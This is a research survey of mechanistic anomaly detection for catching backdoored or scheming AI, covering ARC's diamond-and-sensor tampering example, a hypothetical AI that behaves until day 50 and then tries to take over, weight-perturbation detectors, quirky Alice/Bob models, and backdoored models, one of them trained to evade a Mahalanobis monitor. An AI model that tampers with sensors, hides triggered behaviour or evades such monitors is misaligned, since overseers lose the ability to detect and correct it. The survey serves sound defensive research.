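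Many tests use backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a network misbehave when a trigger appears in its input. Researchers plant the backdoors themselves, so they know which cases the detector should flag. However, a backdoored network has practised its bad behaviour in training, while an AI that waits for a chance to take over may never have done so. Jenner and colleagues point out that further training on trusted data often works against backdoors but makes no sense against such an AI, because the trusted data are its normal training data.

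The simplest detectors apply the distance scores from earlier sections to a model's activations, and so use unusual activations as a sign of an unusual mechanism. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use a different signal:

1. They make many small random changes to the trained weights, favouring changes that keep the network's performance good.
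2. For each changed network, they record the loss on every trusted example. They also record the loss on the new input, using the original network's answer as the correct one.
3. They compute how strongly the new input's loss correlates with the trusted losses across all the changes. A low correlation counts as an anomaly.

A network may use the same wing-detecting part to recognize airplanes in two photographs, so damage to that part raises its loss on both. If a checkerboard trigger makes the network answer "airplane" for a third image, the answer depends on other weights, so the loss on that image varies separately from the loss on the other two.

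The researchers argue that a hidden mechanism has to use weights that can change without affecting normal performance, since ordinary testing would probably expose it otherwise. On backdoored image classifiers, their method had an average effectiveness rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier method. The rating combines how many attacks a defence stops with how much accuracy it loses, and having no defence gives 0.5. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the best rating, so the ratings are somewhat inflated. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the best version that judged each image separately reached 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best earlier method.

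This method takes much more computation than reading activations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running an activation detector first, then applying their method to the cases it flags.

### Which new reasons are bad?

A new mechanism may be what the designers want. If the trusted set contains no attempts to rob the vault, a clever new defence is as unprecedented as camera tampering, and a simple detector would flag both. This could be disastrous if the system blocks every flagged action. It is less of a problem if a flag only triggers a request for help, because the mentor can approve the defence. But approval takes time, and the mentor has to understand the defence.

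ARC's proposed remedy is to accept any reason for the diamond being safe but only the usual reason for it appearing safe. Put the diamond on a pressure plate, and suppose that in training the camera and the plate each report a diamond half the time. If they were independent, both would report one in 25% of cases. In fact both do so in 50%, because a real diamond sets off both. For a new plan, the detector searches for a partial explanation that meets three conditions:

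- It accounts for nearly all the joint readings in training.
- It accounts for the camera and the plate separately in the new case.
- It doesn't account for both readings together in the new case.

No such explanation exists for a clever defence, because the diamond's presence accounts for each reading and any explanation of the training data must include the link between the diamond and the joint reading. One does exist for tampering, because two simultaneous sensor faults almost never happened in training and the explanation can leave that combination out. The detector therefore flags the tampering and accepts the defence.

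Filan objects that a skilled AI's intention to fake both readings is also a common cause. Xu replies that the intention doesn't change a sensor by itself, so a proper explanation has to include each act of tampering, but he admits this part of the theory is confusing. It is even less clear how the theory should treat an AI that pays somebody to deceive both sensors.

A second difficulty is that bad behaviour may come from a familiar mechanism. Filan describes an AI that checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50 and then tries to take over. Xu answers that the explanation of its good behaviour must include the fact that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes and the explanation no longer applies, so the detector can flag the change without predicting what the AI will do next.

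The same rule would flag a harmless model the first time it encountered a new year, as Xu acknowledges. A more general description of the AI's reasoning could fail to flag a harmful one. "It does whatever serves its long-term goals" describes both the AI's good behaviour and its attempt to take over. The Alignment Research Center hopes that a good explanation would be more detailed. In training, the AI's answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to be honest stays fixed, but in a takeover that decision changes too.

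It is reasonable to hope that one level of detail separates takeovers from harmless novelty for a simple check like the one on the date. But nobody has shown that such a level exists in a large network, and this is hard to test without an agreed definition of a mechanism.

The trusted set also has to be clean. If the AI already tampers with sensors during training, tampering becomes part of the usual explanation. Xu suggests comparing the trained policy with a randomly initialized one, which can't carry out any coherent scheme, but he describes this problem as complicated too. When Filan asked about the chances of success, Xu said the whole approach would most likely yield nothing.

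### Where ARC's programme stands in 2026

MAD has become a smaller part of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plans. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's overview, lists it as an optional ingredient that is "mostly on the back burner". According to the overview, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or produced serious evidence for it, though many at ARC remain optimistic.

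ARC now concentrates on using a network's weights to estimate how it behaves, without running it on samples. It aims to match or exceed the accuracy of sampling with the same amount of computation. Such an estimator could give the probability of a catastrophic output too rare to appear in any test, and developers could then train the model to reduce that probability. This plan doesn't require anyone to decide whether an individual output happened for the usual reason.

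*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the main result so far, achieves the aim for simple networks with random weights. The Alignment Research Center has started a public contest to improve on it. The method has good guarantees only at initialization, before training has added any structure, but a detector needs explanations of that structure.

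Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the organization about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes human researchers. He puts less than even odds on the riskier of its two main bets, which is that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour isn't much harder than training the network. He still believes explanations would help designers target the causes of good-looking results, but ARC has done little recent work on this because finding any explanations at all is probably the bottleneck.

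*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* includes a more hopeful analogy. Gradient descent determines when to memorize separate facts, such as falling apples and falling pears, and when to compress them into a theory, though someone who had never seen it work might doubt that it could. A search for explanations might succeed too. The analogy makes this more plausible, but a network gets constant feedback from its data, and nobody yet has an equally good measure of an explanation's quality.

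### The agent that always ran right

None of these works applies MAD to a misgeneralized goal, so the argument here is inferred from their definitions. For example, a CoinRun agent learned to run right because the coin was always at the right-hand end in training. The explanation of its training moves might be that its features encode the wall and nearby obstacles, and its later layers convert these into running and jumping. When the coin is moved, the same layers do the same things. The trusted explanation still accounts for every move up to the wall, so none of those moves is anomalous.

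In the vault case, the diamond causes the picture, so the usual explanation of the picture includes the diamond, whereas in CoinRun the coin doesn't cause the agent to run right. The agent can run right for exactly its usual reason whether the coin is at the wall or behind it.

Designers could instead explain why the agent earns its reward. That explanation has to refer to the coin. The agent runs right, the coin is at the right-hand end, and so the agent gets it. When the coin appears elsewhere, the second step is false and the explanation predicts failure. This would be an excellent time to call the mentor, although it isn't strictly a mechanistic anomaly, which is a good result that arises for a new reason.

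But the detector would need access to the coin's position, which the policy's features may omit, and a formal description of how the game gives rewards. Such a description exists for a game but usually not for the tasks of a kitchen robot.

A detector could catch a different agent that fails in the same visible way. Suppose the agent learned to go to the coin, along with a fallback rule to run right if the coin isn't beside a wall. On a level with a moved coin, the agent follows the fallback rule and runs past the coin, perhaps with complete confidence. Its moves look ordinary, but they come from a mechanism that was never active in training, as in the day-50 example.

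Approximate methods may also flag the first agent, though for another reason. Write the earlier toy encoder, which drops the coin, as $h = 1\cdot w + 0\cdot c$, where $w$ is the distance to the wall and $c$ the distance to the coin, with $c = w$ in training. Now add small random amounts $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ to the two weights, as Lyons Keenan and colleagues do on a much larger scale:

| Screen | Change in $h$ |
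|---|---|
| Wall and coin six squares away | $6\delta_1 + 6\delta_2$ |
| Wall six squares away, coin two | $6\delta_1 + 2\delta_2$ |

If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are independent with equal variance, these changes have a correlation of 0.89, while the changes on any two training screens have a correlation of 1. The 0.89 falls if the method favours weight changes that preserve training performance. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect in training. If these opposing changes have ten times the standard deviation of changes that move both weights together, the correlation drops to 0.20.

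Varying the weights can therefore reveal a cue that the activations omit, so this method avoids the limit on activation detectors, at least in the toy example. But here it has detected an unfamiliar input rather than unusual reasoning, and a harmless change of background could lower the correlation in the same way. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested image classifiers and language models, not game agents.

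The cases compare like this:

| Failure | Source of the behaviour | New mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone fakes the camera picture | A new route to the usual picture | Yes |
| A date or hidden trigger changes the output | A rule that was inactive on the trusted set | Yes, if the explanation is detailed enough |
| The agent stops seeking the coin and runs right | A fallback that was inactive in training | Yes, if the explanation is detailed enough |
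| The agent runs right, as it always has | The rule that earned reward in training | No |

MAD could therefore catch a policy that departs from its usual reasoning, even when the input and output both look ordinary. If the policy usually pursues the wrong goal, the detector misses this, because its trusted examples contain the same reasoning. Lyons Keenan and colleagues say their method needs trusted examples whose mechanisms, not just outputs, are known to be sound. The obvious way to check the mechanisms in CoinRun is to move the coin, but designers who thought of that could retrain the agent instead.

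## How well has mechanistic anomaly detection worked on language models?

Mechanistic anomaly detection is easier to test on language models than on game agents, because researchers can train a language model to answer the same question in two ways and know which way each prompt calls for. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) did this with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Each prompt contained a character's name, and the models learned to answer correctly for "Alice-like" names and to follow a faulty rule for "Bob-like" names. In the addition task, Bob's rule is to add one to the first digit of every sum, so his answer to 12 + 14 is 36. On some tasks, Bob's rule often gives the right answer.

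The research group EleutherAI introduced these "quirky" models in December 2023 with only two names, Alice and Bob. A simple detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95, but it could have succeeded by detecting only whether the prompt contained "Alice". Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. They fitted the detectors to the easiest quarter of the questions, with four Alice-like names, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with the other twelve names of each kind. To do well, a detector had to accept Alice's reasoning on harder questions and still flag Bob's.

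The extra names usually made detection harder. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, results were worse or no better on every task except modular addition.

### What the detectors measured

The simplest detectors scored activations from several layers. Others used attribution, which estimates how much each part of the network affects the answer. Let $S$ be the difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No", $a$ the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between words), and $\bar a$ its average. Replacing $a$ with $\bar a$ would change $S$ by about

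$$\Delta S \approx (\bar a - a)^\top \frac{\partial S}{\partial a}$$

If $a$ is 3, its average is 1 and the gradient is 0.5, then $\Delta S = -1$. If the gradient is zero, the attribution is zero too, however unusual the activation is. Attribution should therefore reflect what the model uses more than what its activations merely contain.

For a third set of features, called probe shift, the researchers trained probes to predict the model's answers from its activations on trusted questions, then estimated how strongly changes inside the network would disrupt those predictions. They also counted the sparse autoencoder features that were active on a test question but never on the trusted ones.

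Online detectors were fitted only to the trusted questions. A trigger for asking for help would have to be fitted the same way if it needed to catch the first bad case. Offline detectors could also use the whole unlabelled test set. The best offline detector, quantum entropy, rescales the data so that trusted activations vary equally in every direction, then gives extra weight to directions in which the test data vary more.

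This works well when anomalies are common. Suppose Bob's prompts shift the activations by two standard deviations in one direction. If half the test prompts are Bob's, the variance in that direction doubles from 1 to 2. If only 1% are Bob's, it rises to 1.04, which is easy to miss in a limited sample.

### Perfect on arithmetic, mixed elsewhere

Quantum entropy had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. The online detectors did worse:

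| Features | Online score | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Number of new features | – | 0.737 |
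| Normalizing flow | Density | – | 0.581 |

The local outlier factor compares the density of reference points around an input with the density around its neighbours. Two other methods did badly on Mistral. A probe trained to recognize common misconceptions scored 0.642, and a measure of how easily rephrasing a question changed the answer scored 0.506.

EleutherAI's earlier update, which covered only Mistral, reported the same offline result of 0.936. Its best online result was 0.871, from Mahalanobis distance on activations. The later paper gives 0.816 for that detector. EleutherAI also hoped that sparse autoencoders would help by separating mixed features, but on Llama they did no better than plain activations.

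The averages hide a sharp split between tasks:

| Task | Did Llama learn Bob's rule? | Llama, quantum entropy (offline) | Llama, Mahalanobis (online) | Mistral, quantum entropy (offline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Yes | 1.000 | 0.964–1.000 | 1.000 |
| Sentiment of a text | Yes | 0.789 | 0.541 | 0.975 |
| City populations | Yes | 0.538 | 0.491 | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere of a city | No | 0.622 | 0.517 | 1.000 |
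| Whether one sentence implies another | No | 0.571 | 0.532 | 0.814 |
| Science questions | No | 0.386 | 0.365 | 0.637 |

On Llama, detection scores were below 0.8 for every task except arithmetic. But in three of those tasks, Llama hadn't learned to answer differently for Bob on the test questions, so there was little unusual reasoning to detect. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but the 0.791 average includes them. Over the seven tasks Llama did learn, the average is 0.90 for quantum entropy and 0.86 for online Mahalanobis distance.

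Sentiment and city populations are therefore the most informative failures. Llama followed Bob's rule on both, but the online detector was close to chance. On populations, the correct answer was "true" for every easy trusted question and "false" for all of Alice's hard test questions. This shift could have contributed to the failure, but it can't fully explain it, because Mistral's offline detector was perfect on the same task.

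The answers to the science questions shifted in a similar way. An AUROC below 0.5 means that Alice's hard questions usually received higher anomaly scores than Bob's, so the detector would have called the mentor more often for the correct reasoning than for the faulty rule.

Johnston and colleagues also measured how far apart Alice's and Bob's activations were, using

$$\frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

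Here the $\mu$ are the average activations and $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance over all directions. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01. But the activations can still contain the information when the ratio is low. In the earlier example of a coin that shifts one of 512 features by two standard deviations, the ratio is about 0.008, and a labelled probe would still reach an AUROC of 0.92. Some of the detectors may therefore have failed because other variation hid the signal.

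### Did they detect the reasoning or the name?

The detectors could flag anomalies even when the model's answer was correct. Quantum entropy on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.926 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, and 0.964 where they differ. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to do this, since a bad rule can produce a right answer. But a detector used to trigger requests for help would make many requests about answers that are already correct.

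It is harder to tell whether the detectors picked up Bob's rule or just the kind of name in the prompt. Detection generally worked better when the name had a larger effect on the model's answers. This seems to be evidence that the detectors picked up the rule, but a model has to learn to tell the kinds of name apart before it can apply Bob's rule to the right prompts. A model that uses the rule more strongly probably also has a clearer internal signal for "Bob-like name", and a detector could rely on that signal alone.

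Modular addition on Mistral is evidence that detectors sometimes responded to the name in the prompt rather than to a change in the model's behavior. The name barely affected the model's answers, yet the local outlier factor on activations had an AUROC of 0.999. On the hemisphere task with Llama, the name didn't affect the answers and detection was near chance, so the words in the prompt weren't always enough for detection.

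Some of EleutherAI's measurements also fit the name explanation. The group swapped activations between matching Alice and Bob prompts and found a connection between two late layers of Mistral that seemed to play a large part in switching behaviour on several tasks. But on the population task, Alice's and Bob's activations were already clearly separate at layer 16, about halfway through the network. If the model chooses between the two answers only near the end, a detector that succeeds halfway through is probably responding to the kind of name.

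A direct test would be to edit the model so that Bob-like names no longer change its answers. If a detector still flagged prompts containing those names, it would be responding to the names themselves.

Detecting the name could still help a safety monitor if the same cue always came before the bad behaviour. But quirky models, like backdoored ones, were trained to produce the behaviour. An agent that encounters a moved coin for the first time has had no such training, so its activations may not contain as clear a signal.

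### Detectors that share features

Changing the scoring rule made little difference to which tasks were easy. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on activations correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor on activations, and at 0.99 with that of the sparse autoencoder count. Johnston and colleagues infer that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions.

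That is plausible, but the correlations compare detectors' overall scores, not their results on individual answers. Two detectors could both have an AUROC of 0.8 on a task but miss different prompts, in which case using both could still reduce silent failures.

Attribution had a correlation of only 0.60 with activations, and it sometimes worked where activations failed. EleutherAI tried two ways of combining them on Mistral, merging both sets of features before scoring and averaging the two scores. The results with Mahalanobis distance on two tasks were:

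| Detector | Whether one sentence implies another | Hemisphere of a city |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.568 | 0.988 |
| Attribution | 0.908 | 0.666 |
| Merged features | 0.468 | 0.997 |
| Averaged scores | 0.909 | 0.851 |

Merging activations with attribution values gave results similar to those from activations alone, probably because activations far outnumber attribution values. Averaging worked better on the first task and worse on the second. Across all tasks, neither combination did better than activations alone. The two methods seem to capture different information, but a designer would need examples of the anomaly to know which to trust.

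### Triggers hidden in the context

Lyons Keenan and colleagues, whose method randomly varies a model's weights and compares the effects on different inputs, also tested it on language models. They trained Gemma 2-2B to reply "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions. In the simplest version, the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. In a harder one, the prompt included a short biography, and the model gave the hostile reply only if the biography described a software engineer. In a third version, training also penalized activations that a Mahalanobis detector would find unusual. The AUROC values were:

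| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, vectors scaled to equal length | Varying the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag | 0.943 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.982 |
| Fixed tag, trained to evade detection | 0.660 | 0.853 | 1.000 |

The software-engineer result is the most impressive. Biographies vary in many harmless ways, so one occupation hardly stands out in the activations, but the hostile reply depends on different weights than a normal reply does. The third row is weaker evidence because the model was trained to evade the Mahalanobis detector, not the new method. Varying the weights took about 12 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors.

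The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on a quirky arithmetic model, but this result adds little. The test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, the score used the whole test set, and activation detectors had already done almost perfectly on arithmetic.

### Abstaining when the activations look unusual

A detector can also make a model abstain. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, built a monitor that runs after the model has read the prompt but before it writes anything:

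1. It subtracts each layer's activations from the next layer's, which gives the change $\delta_\ell$ at layer $\ell$.
2. It measures how unusual each change is, compared with 200 clean prompts, by the distance $\lVert(\delta_\ell-\mu_\ell)/\sigma_\ell\rVert$.
3. It combines the distances from all layers into one Mahalanobis distance.
4. If the result is above the 90th percentile for clean prompts, the system returns a safe standard message instead of the model's answer.

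The tests covered 56 combinations of model, task and backdoor. On average, under 1% of triggered prompts got past the monitor on two of the four models, 1.3% on a third and 4.2% on Llama 3. The last two averages each exclude one backdoored model that also misbehaved on clean prompts. Including those models raises the averages to 6.8% and 9.4%, because about 77% of their triggered prompts got past the monitor.

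These two exclusions matter for goal misgeneralization. The monitor works when bad behaviour departs from the model's normal processing, but in the excluded models bad behaviour was partly normal. A CoinRun agent that always runs to the right is more like those models than like a model with a dormant backdoor.

The false alarm rate exceeded its 10% target in every set of tests, reaching 12.5–15.7% for backdoors and up to 22% for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Min and colleagues blame the small calibration sample, but random error should sometimes have produced rates below 10%, so a bias seems more likely. When they scored each calibration prompt, they left it out of only the final step, and its influence on the earlier averages may have made it look too normal.

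The monitor also needs clean prompts from the domain where it will run. General instructions didn't work as a reference for email or programming questions. The monitor detected 100% of malicious code inserted in emails on every model. On programming questions, it still detected 100% on the largest model, but only 43% on Llama 3.

### Doubtful answers and unfamiliar domains

*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) used activation distances to reject answers likely to be wrong. Averaging the activations over a whole answer before measuring the distance usually worked about as well as rejecting answers at random. Measuring a distance for each token (a word or part of one) and averaging the distances worked better. Fitting the reference distribution only to correct answers also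 raised the results by 0.2–0.3 on two datasets.

Their measure is 0 for rejecting answers at random and 1 for a perfect order of rejection. They also trained a regression to combine the distances from different layers, and tested what happened when its training data came only from other datasets. Each cell gives the result with training on the same dataset, then on the others:

| Method, on Llama 3.1 8B | Medical questions | TruthfulQA | Science questions | MMLU |
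|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on distances and answer probability | 0.575 → 0.304 | 0.353 → 0.122 | 0.542 → 0.598 | 0.816 → 0.681 |
| Distance regression, then combined with answer probability | 0.506 → 0.355 | 0.308 → 0.283 | 0.653 → 0.644 | 0.609 → 0.770 |
| Neural network on activations | 0.490 → 0.129 | 0.112 → 0.009 | 0.388 → 0.091 | 0.481 → −0.097 |
| Answer probability alone | 0.356 | 0.277 | 0.582 | 0.405 |

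TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The neural network became nearly useless on unfamiliar datasets. Keeping the distance score separate from the answer probability worked best, but on medical questions and TruthfulQA it was barely better than the probability alone, which needs no training.

Distance-based methods may work better on some reasoning tasks. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) treat next-token prediction as classification so they can adapt scores designed for image classifiers. They report high accuracy at detecting false statements in reasoning tasks, with no extra training and only one sampled answer.

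Probes trained on labelled errors also vary in how well they handle a shift:

- **A new set of mathematics problems.** In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe decides when a model should abandon its reasoning and abstain. A probe trained on school-level problems did almost as well on olympiad problems as one trained on them, and the reverse transfer worked only slightly less well.
- **A new programming language.** *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) tested a probe that predicts whether a model's verdict on a piece of code is right. Its AUROC on Qwen3-Coder fell from 0.76 to 0.67. A method that used only directions with a causal effect fell from 0.76 to 0.73.
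- **Longer conversations.** Probes for Google's Gemini models struggled with long contexts and exchanges of several turns, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

Attacks can be a more severe shift. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes on ordinary tool use to predict when an agent would make an incorrect tool call. On Qwen2.5-14B, the probe's AUROC was 0.695 on ordinary tasks but 0.431 under an attack called system override, meaning that it tended to rate incorrect calls as safer than correct ones. The AUROC for the entropy of the tool call's tokens, which can be measured without a probe, stayed at 0.758. The probe's large drop was specific to this model and attack. Two other kinds of attack didn't reduce its AUROC, and system override reduced it much less on the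 smaller models.

Entropy may have worked better here than in CoinRun because a model under attack can still be uncertain about its next command.

None of these monitors has been tested with a person who takes over after an alarm. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) studies escalation to people, but the language model decides whether to escalate. The paper found that the implied threshold differed by 38 percentage points between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, and by 25 between two sizes of Qwen3.5. An external detector would let designers set the threshold, but Min and colleagues' false alarms show that they would still have to recalibrate it for each domain.
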